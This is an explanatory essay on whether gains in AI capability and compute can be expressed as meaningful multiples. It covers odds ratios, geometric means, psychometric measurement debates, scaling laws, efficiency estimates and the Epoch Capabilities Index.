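The same mathematics applies to a benchmark if each question counts as an opponent and each right answer as a win. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and a model that scores 33% has odds of 1 to 2, which makes the higher scorer twice as strong. On the mathematics test above, the student who scored 6 out of 10 has odds of 3 to 2 and the student who scored 4 has odds of 2 to 3, so their strengths differ by a factor of 2.25. Few people would accept 2.25 as the ratio of their mathematical abilities either.

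But odds depend on the format of the contest as well as the skill of the contestants. Suppose A wins 60% of single games against B, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. If they instead play matches of 101 games, and whoever wins more games wins the match, A wins about 98% of the matches. The odds are then roughly 50 to 1, even though neither player has improved.

Lewis made the same point with a hiring example in which Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can reliably detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, but if the employer can only detect differences of 50%, they will look much closer. Her odds of getting the job can therefore change enormously without any change in her productivity.

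Extreme odds can also come from a narrow advantage. The best chess programs never lose to a human, which on this scale would make them infinitely stronger. Lewis attributed this more to their avoiding clear mistakes than to brilliant moves, because nobody loses a high-level game without making a clear mistake. Most work also has no opponent. If one model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but its code might be only slightly better each time.

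### Multiplying gains of different kinds

A forecaster can also reach 100,000 by multiplying several smaller improvements. For example, in one year AI might become 1,000 times cheaper, work 10 times faster, and complete tasks 10 times as long. Each of these is a sound multiple because dollars, seconds and hours all have true zeros, but their product is not a sound multiple.

Multiplying factors is valid when their product measures a single quantity. In the previous section, Greenblatt could multiply the number of AI copies by their speed because the product is the total amount of work they do. The cost of a task is also a valid product, of the number of tokens it takes and the price per token. Multiplying cheapness, speed and task length doesn't give a quantity of anything, so the result has no unit, and a 100,000-fold increase in it doesn't mean the world has 100,000 times as much of something.

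One could invent a unit for the product of the three gains, but it would matter only to someone who valued them all in that proportion. A company that leaves its jobs running overnight gains little from a tenfold increase in speed, and another company may have no long tasks to give the system.

The gains also overlap. If developers find a way to run an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, each answer costs about a tenth as much and could arrive up to ten times sooner. Multiplying the two gains gives 100, although both come from the same tenfold saving. Other gains partly cancel. A task ten times as long may take ten times as many tokens, so a 1,000-fold fall in token prices would make it only 100 times cheaper than the shorter task used to be. The cheapest model is often not the one that can do the longest tasks, so there may be no single system with all three improvements.

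The product also depends on how many improvements the forecaster lists. If models can also read documents ten times as long, the product becomes a million. An average does not grow this way, but its value depends on which kind of average the forecaster uses. For the three original gains, the ordinary average is 340, and the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is about 46.

### Averaging ratios

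In the 1980s, computer designers tested machines on several programs, divided each result by that of a reference machine, and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace showed in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) that the ordinary average of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions.

Averaging score ratios across tests can give contradictory results, depending on which system is the baseline. For example, system A scores 1 on one test and 10 on another, and system B scores 10 and 1. With B as the baseline, A's ratios are 0.1 and 10, so A is on average 5.05 times better than B. With A as the baseline, B's ratios are 10 and 0.1, so B is on average 5.05 times better than A.

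The ordinary average of ratios gives more weight to gains than to equivalent losses. A tenfold gain raises a ratio from 1 to 10, an increase of 9, while a tenfold loss lowers it from 1 to 0.1, a decrease of 0.9. On a base-10 logarithmic scale the changes are +1 and −1, which cancel. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is 1 for 0.1 and 10, so neither system is better on average, whichever one is the baseline.

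Comparing geometric means is also meaningful, because the result doesn't depend on the tests' units. Suppose the first test uses a unit ten times smaller, so that A's score rises from 1 to 10 and B's from 10 to 100, while their scores on the second test stay at 10 and 1. The ordinary averages, which were both 5.5, become 10 for A and 50.5 for B. The geometric means both grow by the same factor, so the two systems still tie.

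A consistent answer can still be wrong. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, argued that a computer should be judged by how long it takes to finish its owner's actual work, and reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace to show this. Program 1 has a weight of 60% and program 2 a weight of 40%. The numbers are running times, so lower is better.

| Processor | Program 1 | Program 2 | Weighted average time | Weighted geometric mean |
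|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Processor Y has the best geometric mean but takes the longest to do the work. Smith called the geometric mean "consistently wrong". By his account, Fleming and Wallace agreed that one should simply average raw times, so the dispute was over what to do with times after dividing them by a reference machine's times. Smith proposed adding up the times first and comparing machines afterwards.

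Smith is right when there is a common unit and a known workload. A firm that knows which tasks it needs done can add up the hours or dollars each AI system would take. But no such total exists for benchmarks in mathematics, translation and programming. The geometric mean is the better way to average ratios across such benchmarks, provided no score is zero, since a single zero makes the mean zero.

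Using logarithms does not settle which tests to include or how much each should count. If someone adds a near-copy of the first test to the example above, B has two tenfold leads to A's one, and the geometric mean makes B about 2.2 times better. Adding a near-copy of the second test instead would put A ahead by the same factor. A common approach is to use statistics to reduce many benchmarks to between one and three underlying abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that this is hard to reconcile with how uneven models' abilities are, and prefers to define a moderate set of abilities in advance. To get a single multiple, someone would still have to decide how much each ability counts.

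### Whether ability is a quantity at all

Better tests and averages would not help if ability is not a quantity. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argued that psychometricians, who design tests of ability and personality, have always assumed that these attributes are quantities without seriously checking. Stevens described intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. He tolerated psychologists averaging the scores because this often gave useful results.

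Michell's starting point is that order does not imply quantity, because the levels of an attribute can be ordered without adding up the way lengths do. The difference between two lengths is itself a length, and lengths can be added together, so one rod can be exactly twice as long as another. Psychologists have theories about why one test question is harder than another, but none about what would make a question require exactly double the ability.

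Many modern tests rely on a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, but an argument by Michell casts doubt on whether it fills this gap. In one form of the model, the chance of a correct answer is ability ÷ (ability + difficulty), the same formula as Bradley–Terry with the question as the opponent. Michell imagined that testers could remove every source of error, such as distraction and luck. Each person would then correctly answer every question up to a certain difficulty and fail all the harder ones. The results would rank people and questions but contain no information about the distances between them.

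In other sciences, removing error makes measurement more precise. Michell compared the Rasch model to the case of an astronomer who sees planets around a distant star through a haze but finds that they vanish when the haze clears. The astronomer would suspect that the haze had produced them.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh had already defended such models in *Why psychometrics is not pathological* (2004), arguing that psychometricians use probabilities to deal with measurement error, not because they have stopped thinking critically. Lewis suggested another reply, that success may really be partly a matter of chance, so the probabilities carry information about ability itself. This reply may work better for AI than for people. Researchers can reset a model and give it the same problem a thousand times, and a model that succeeds 700 times seems to really differ from one that succeeds 300 times.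 But these trials still give only the odds of success on those problems, so all the limits of odds still apply.

Michell thought that a good fit between the Rasch model and test data is weak evidence that ability is a quantity, because test designers usually throw out the questions that fit badly. He proposed a more direct check, which compares a more able person's chance of answering a harder question correctly with a less able person's chance on an easier one. Who has the better chance depends on how far apart the people and the questions are, not just on their order. If ability is a quantity, a large set of these comparisons has to fit together in particular ways. As of 2008, nobody had worked out all the necessary checks.

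In later work Michell went further and argued that ability probably isn't a quantity. Moving from easy mathematics questions to moderate ones takes different knowledge and skills than moving from moderate questions to very hard ones. If those two gaps differ in kind, it makes no sense to ask which is larger.

The main reply comes from the history of temperature. Medieval followers of Aristotle similarly concluded that heat has degrees but no amounts, because two warm bodies placed together do not make a greater heat, whereas two rods placed end to end make a greater length. Early instruments, called thermoscopes, seemed to support this view because they could show only that one thing was hotter than another. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, credits the chemist Joseph Black, working around 1760, with making it possible to tell a true thermometer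 from a thermoscope.

No single experiment proved that temperature was a quantity. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, an account of the philosopher Hasok Chang's work, explains that scientists first needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, which turned out not to be completely fixed. They also needed ways to compare different instruments and to extend the scale to temperatures at which ordinary thermometers stop working. Optimists about psychology think that ability could also be shown to be a quantity through this kind of work. Michell replied that the success of temperature does not mean that everything that varies by degree will turn out to be a quantity.

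Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, concludes that Michell's argument does not settle the matter. In that argument, mathematical ability is just a collection of different skills. Students then could not even be consistently ranked by ability, because two students can each have skills that the other lacks. Many psychometricians instead think of ability as a hidden cause of test results, and a hidden cause could well be a quantity. But Larroulet Philippi adds that assuming such a quantity exists isn't enough. Researchers have to build theories that use it to make successful numerical predictions, and they have not done so for most human attributes.

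Lewis thought AI might be easier to measure than people in some respects, since models do not get tired and researchers can alter them in controlled ways. The scaling laws that relate compute to prediction error are also unusually regular. But early thermometer makers had advantages that AI researchers lack. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands perfectly evenly as it warms, but mercury and alcohol thermometers gave only slightly different readings. Measures of AI differ in the whole shape of progress they show, since the capability index rises roughly in a straight line while task lengths grow exponentially. Researchers also have very few fixed points to check either measure against.

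## Evidence from training compute and efficiency experiments

The best-tested effect of extra training compute is on how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a text token by token and gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers score it by its *loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. A probability of 5% for the actual next token gives a loss of about 3.0 on that token, and a probability of 8% gives a loss of about 2.5.

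### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many models. Its usual form is:

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, and *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other term is the reducible error, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

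In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found an exponent α of about 0.05 for models whose size was optimal for their compute. They expected the curve to flatten eventually, but their formula did not include the constant *E*, which accounts for this. Later researchers added *E* because the formula then fitted the data better, according to *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024).

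With α at 0.05, ten times more compute multiplies the reducible error by 0.89, a cut of 11%. Five such steps, or 100,000 times more compute, cut it by about 44%. Each OOM gives the same proportional cut wherever the developer starts, and Kaplan and colleagues found that this pattern held over eight OOMs of compute. This is the main reason to count compute in OOMs, since each extra trillion operations reduces the error by less than the one before.

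The size of the cut depends on the exponent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) subtracted a floor of 1.9 before fitting and got an exponent of 0.093 for a modern design, which raises the cut from 44% to 66%. They also cite an earlier estimate of 0.154, which would raise it to 83%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, accordingly treats a scaling law as a local description of one set of experiments rather than a universal law.

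Even a perfect scaling law would predict a model's error, not its capability. If a model has a loss of 3.0, a floor of 1.9 and an α of 0.05, 100,000 times more compute lowers its loss to about 2.52. That change can be described as a 44% cut in reducible error, a 16% cut in total error, or a rise from 5% to 8% in the typical probability the model gives the right token. We can't tell from any of these figures whether the new model can write a working program. The loss is an average over every token, but most tokens in a proof or program are routine, and a few decide whether it is correct. The numbers also depend on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their fitted constants have no fundamental meaning.

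### Defining effective compute

To calculate effective compute, a researcher picks a reference method and finds how its loss falls with compute. If a new method reaches some loss with compute *C*(new), its effective compute *C*(eff) is the solution of:

*L*(reference method, *C*(eff)) = *L*(new method, *C*(new))

The efficiency gain is *C*(eff) ÷ *C*(new).

The most direct way to measure an efficiency gain is to train models to an old standard with newer methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's finding that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, the leading image-recognition model of 2012, with 44 times less compute. But this comparison works only for a level of performance that somebody has already reached with the old method. Measuring a current frontier model's effective compute this way would require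 training a 2012 design with an enormous amount of compute. Nobody does this, so researchers extrapolate the old method's scaling law.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that if the old method levels off, matching the new one might take infinite compute, which would leave the gain undefined. Suppose the old method has a loss of 3.0, a floor of 2.5 and an α of 0.05.

| Loss the new method reaches | Extra compute the old method needs to match it |
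|---|---|
| 2.78 | about 100,000× |
| 2.75 | about 1 million× |
| 2.60 | about 10¹⁴× |
| 2.51 | about 10³⁴× |
| 2.50 or lower | no amount is enough |

Close to the lowest loss the old method can reach, tiny improvements in loss produce extremely large efficiency multiples, and below that floor the multiple is undefined. A reported gain of 10³⁴ mostly reflects how close the old method was to its limit. The multiple is also undefined for practical tasks that the old method could never learn at any scale but the new method can.

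### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate for language models. They gathered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with their losses on Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of English text. Their starting point was a scaling law with separate terms for the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

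Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Better methods can be modeled as extra parameters and extra data, with both assumed to grow by a fixed percentage each year. For example, if a newer model predicts as well as an older one with twice as many parameters, its effective size is twice its actual size. The fitted growth rates show how quickly the compute needed to reach a given loss has fallen.

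In their preferred version it halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The common figure of "3-fold a year" comes from this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, 2-fold to 6-fold, from a 2024 study.

From 2014 to 2023, this rate compounds to about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation, for good reasons. Their data did not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain. Some new methods may help only large models, and some older designs are more efficient at small scale. They did not think their results showed that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a huge one.

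Developers also adopted better methods and bought more chips at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically in the historical record. Gundlach and colleagues cite a later argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could shrink the estimated total by about an order of magnitude.

### Testing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with *ablations*, in which a researcher swaps one component of a modern model for its older equivalent and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They used a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Google researchers introduced the Transformer design in 2017, and most language models have used it since.

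Most of the gains were small. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its inputs, reduced it by 1.17. Another step keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Moving that step earlier reduced compute by a factor of 1.87, while simplifying it gave only 1.09. A better optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave 1.67. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments made almost no difference.

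The gains also did not multiply. When the researchers reverted four components at once, they measured a 1.33-fold loss of efficiency, far less than the 3.55-fold loss implied by the separate results. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, and measured a 7.9-fold gain, where multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold. They think this happens because components suit each other, so putting one old part into a modern design can do more harm than the part did in its original design.

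The total was about 76-fold, even with generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token. That is nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure.

A second set of experiments explained most of the gap. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the Transformer's lead grows with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to get within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times less to get within 2.5. A Transformer with 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the later improvements reduced the compute needed by roughly the same factor at every size.

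The researchers then extended these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data (the "Chinchilla" rule) | 3.7× |
| All the other improvements they included | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The total gain from better language-model methods over the same period depends on how large a model is trained. It could be only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 3,360-fold at the larger scale. The first two rows make up 88% of the larger total, measured logarithmically.

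Because the extrapolation is long, small errors in the exponents change the total a lot. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the curves still match the losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations. The finding that the gain depends on scale is much more certain than the total.

Other evidence suggests that the experiments missed some efficiency gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't account for any of this. Better training data may be part of the explanation, since Gundlach and colleagues did not test it themselves. Their study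 also stops at 2023.

### Why compute growth and efficiency growth do not simply multiply

Forecasters often treat compute and efficiency as separate sources of progress, each with its own yearly growth factor. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies 1.5-fold better hardware, 2.5-fold higher investment and 3-fold better algorithms to get 11.25, and rounds this down to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year.

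A model's effective compute is defined as its physical compute times its efficiency gain over the reference method, so multiplying the two is valid at any single point in time. But it is a mistake to use their yearly growth factors to forecast a future where compute grows at a different rate, because part of the growth in efficiency may come from the growth in compute.

With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows about 1.9-fold with each fivefold increase in compute. If developers used five times more compute every year, a researcher who used the LSTM as the reference method would therefore record 1.9-fold "algorithmic progress" and a 9.3-fold rise in effective compute each year, even if nobody improved on the Transformer. If developers then stopped adding compute, measured efficiency would stop rising, but a forecaster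 who treated the 1.9 as a fixed annual factor would still expect it to rise about 23-fold over the next five years.

Estimates of efficiency progress can depend heavily on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on more compute each year. Their efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at 2-fold when measured against ordinary Transformers. Both figures are correct, but only the second compares the new models with something a developer might otherwise use today.

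This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. He took a rate of 0.5 OOM a year from a period when compute was growing fast, and assumed that research alone could produce ten years of gains at that rate in a single year. If much of the historical rate came from running the Transformer at larger and larger scales, research alone produced less than 0.5 OOM a year, and ten years of research compressed into one would produce less than 5 OOM.

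A defender could answer that automated researchers would start from today's enormous training runs, so they would get the large gain at once if they found another method whose advantage grows with scale. That seems right, but they would first have to find it, and Aschenbrenner expected them to test ideas on small models, where such a method may look unremarkable or even worse than the current one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a shortage of compute could therefore slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use.

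Greenblatt's conversion of effective compute into copies, speed and skill has the same problem, because it assigned one fixed value to each order of magnitude (OOM). An OOM from a new architecture may not bring the same mix of the three as an OOM from more chips.

### Yearly estimates from 2-fold to 60-fold

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold for the yearly fall in compute needed to reach a given capability. The range is wide mainly because researchers hold different things fixed.

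Estimates based on loss count only the gains from the main training run on text, so they miss the later improvements that Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling". Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to include these by replacing loss with a capability score estimated from many benchmarks. They looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained each generation at several sizes with one recipe, so the researchers could see how much the score rose with compute alone. They credited any further rise at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate was a 6-fold gain a year, but it could be anywhere from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. The newest Llama generation gave about 20-fold, while the older two gave 4-fold and 5-fold. The researchers also assumed that gains don't depend on scale, because they had too little data to test this.

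The figure near 60-fold comes from an analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of a popular benchmark index, the analyst found the first model to reach it and then each later model that did so with less training compute than any before. The slope of the line through these models is the rate of *catch-up*, or how fast the training compute needed for an existing capability falls. The weighted average across levels was 57-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. In one fast example, from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

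Catch-up can easily be faster than progress at the frontier. Later developers know that the goal is reachable, and they can train small models on the output of large ones. They can also let a model think for longer before it answers, which saves training compute but uses more compute for each answer. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks.

A critic objected that the rates for single levels ranged from 1.2-fold a year to more than 19,000-fold across different versions of the analysis, and that a few models with unusually wasteful training might drive the result. The analyst removed two models suspected of this, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, and still got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The critic accepted that the second objection was wrong, and also thought 3-fold was too low for catch-up. The analyst's own overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that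 the true rate was between 2-fold and 200-fold. That wide interval is a better guide than the 57-fold figure because the levels disagree so much.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. Its main estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli derives this from the falling price of reaching that score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

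| Estimate | Gain per year | What stays fixed | What else can raise the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Loss, with the LSTM as reference | Growth in compute |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5× | GPT-2's loss | Better training data |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7× | Loss on standard texts | Better data, growth in compute |
| Tadepalli | 3.2× | Score on one science test | Compute here is for running models, not training them |
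| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | Capability score from many benchmarks | Later training, longer thinking |
| Catch-up analysis, median | 16× | Score on a benchmark index | Copying from larger models, longer thinking |
| Catch-up analysis, average | 57× | Score on a benchmark index | The same, plus a few extreme levels |

At 2.7-fold a year, a 100,000-fold gain takes about 11.6 years, and at 57-fold a year it takes about 2.8. The faster rate shows how soon a small developer might match an existing model, which matters for preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading widely. Using it to forecast how soon a leading developer will surpass that model is a mistake.

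*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that training compute at the frontier rose nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared by all developers produced only a 7.5-fold gain. Developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability, so choosing another company's model as the reference can change the estimate of progress by as much as a year of catch-up at the fastest rate.

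Tadepalli also explains why making AI many times more efficient does not by itself make it many times more capable. He treats efficiency as the amount of work a unit of compute does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability as the share of tasks that AI can perform at all. Greater efficiency gives a company more automated workers, but more copies of a weak model may be a poor substitute for a strong one, just as no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

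### What a tenfold increase buys

So far "compute" has mostly meant pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning, or for inference, where the finished model works longer on each question. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that a tenfold increase in compute yields very different gains in each of the three.

Ord's main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord worked out that each covered about a hundredfold range. Using a hundred times more compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using a hundred times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about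 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fitted this well, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times more.

Ord included pre-training by using two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute helps about as much as 100 times more pre-training compute. Pre-training compute grew roughly 100-fold from each GPT generation to the next, up to GPT-4. The last column below applies his ratios to a 100,000-fold increase.

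| Where the compute goes | Increase that matches one GPT generation | Pre-training increase that 100,000× would match |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100× | 100,000× |
| Inference | 1,000× | about 2,200× |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000× | about 46× |

These ratios are rough because they come from a handful of charts, mostly for competition mathematics and mostly from one company, and Ord called the link to pre-training an educated guess. Still, a forecast of "100,000 times more compute" means little unless the forecaster specifies which kind of compute will grow.

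Steps of equal width on a logarithmic axis can also differ greatly in cost. When reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, so the improvement added little to the cost of training. Once the two are equal, as xAI indicated for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, which makes training 5.5 times as expensive. With inference, the developer or the customer pays for the extra compute every time someone uses the model.

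Ord concluded that the cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that progress from adding compute would slow. But Epoch AI's capability index kept rising in a straight line into late 2026. Ord's cost calculations can still be right if developers made reinforcement learning more efficient or paid for more compute.

### Effective compute as a safety threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what protections they then need. The first version, from September 2023, required tests after every 4-fold increase in effective compute (0.6 orders of magnitude). It also required tests every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more dangerous without a new training run.

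In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this schedule with a check on whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. It kept the 4-fold multiple but applied it to performance on automated tests in risky fields. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques also triggered an assessment. In both versions Anthropic used the multiple only to decide when to test, and it chose a model's protections based on what the model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon.

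The 2024 version used a multiple to define one danger, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and set the threshold at two years' growth at that rate within a single year, or roughly 1,000-fold. A 100,000-fold increase equals about 3.2 years of progress at Anthropic's estimated rate, or five years at the tenfold yearly rate in *From AGI to ASI*.

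## Evidence from benchmark scores combined into one index

Effective compute is an input, so developers still need benchmarks to find out what a model can do. Each benchmark is useful only for a while. A model that is bad at mathematics and one that is much worse both score 0% on a hard test, while two excellent models both score close to 100% on an easy one. The floor and ceiling are not always 0% and 100%, because guessing earns about 25% on questions with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

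Most benchmarks reach their ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so no single benchmark can cover the period from GPT-2 to today. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, while the reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

### Joining the benchmarks

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues linked benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Suppose an older model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a newer model was tested on the medium benchmark and a hard one. The medium benchmark makes it possible to compare the two models, and also to compare the easy benchmark with the hard one, although neither model was tested on both of those.

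The researchers gave each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, on the same scale. They then searched for the set of numbers that best reproduced all the known scores, using this formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The link function σ converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Ho and colleagues used the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and nearly straight in between. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

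For example, suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The curve reaches 88% at *x* = 2 and 27% at *x* = −1, so the first model is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is one unit below it. The models are three units apart.

The same two scores imply a different distance if the slope is different. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the current scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses this method. The last row of the table applies the formula to the two scores above.

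| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Distance between scores of 27% and 88% | about 37 points | about 14 points |

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. With one number per model and two per benchmark, the formula accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. It accounted for less on some individual benchmarks, averaging 71% on those with more than 25 scores.

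### A straight line over time and against compute

The capability of the best models rose roughly linearly from 2023, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The formula uses no dates or compute figures, so the linear trend is not built into it. The researchers repeated the analysis 100 times with some benchmarks removed at random, and nearly always got a rate between 0.43 and 0.64.

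One of their units is worth about 24 points on the current index, so 0.55 units is about 13 points. That is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for reasoning models, against 6 for the others. These are some of the values behind the two trends, from data that Epoch AI collected on September 1, 2026:

| Model | Released | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
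| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.5 points wide, or nearly half a year of progress at 14 points a year, so its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro could easily be measurement error. No model released in July or the first half of August beat Claude Fable 5. By mid-August the trend line had reached 164.5, two points above the best model's score, which was still within the range Epoch AI expected. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. Extending the line to early December 2026 gives about 169, with a 90% range of 165 to 175.

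The index also rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute within each of the three Llama generations that Ho and colleagues used to estimate efficiency gains. On average, ten times more compute added about 0.39 units, or roughly 9 points on the current scale.

If that line continued, 100,000 times more compute would add about 1.9 units. That equals about three and a half years of progress at 0.55 units a year, or slightly less than two jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The lowest and highest of the three Llama slopes give gains of 1.4 and 2.3 units. This is a long extrapolation, since no Llama generation covers anything close to a 100,000-fold range of compute.

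### Why the index has no multiples

Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged. So does multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by a constant and dividing every slope by that constant. The benchmark scores therefore can't determine where zero is or how large a unit is, so someone has to choose both.

Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, so GPT-5's score was 46% higher. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5's score only 15% higher. The percentage depends on where the scale places zero, so neither figure measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

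A gain in index points can be converted into a multiple of the odds of success, as with chess ratings, but the multiple depends on the benchmark because benchmarks have different slopes. A gain of 14 points multiplies a model's odds by about 19 on ARC-AGI and by about 3 on WeirdML. At the recent pace, a 100,000-fold rise in the odds would take about four years (55 points) on ARC-AGI and about ten years (144 points) on WeirdML.

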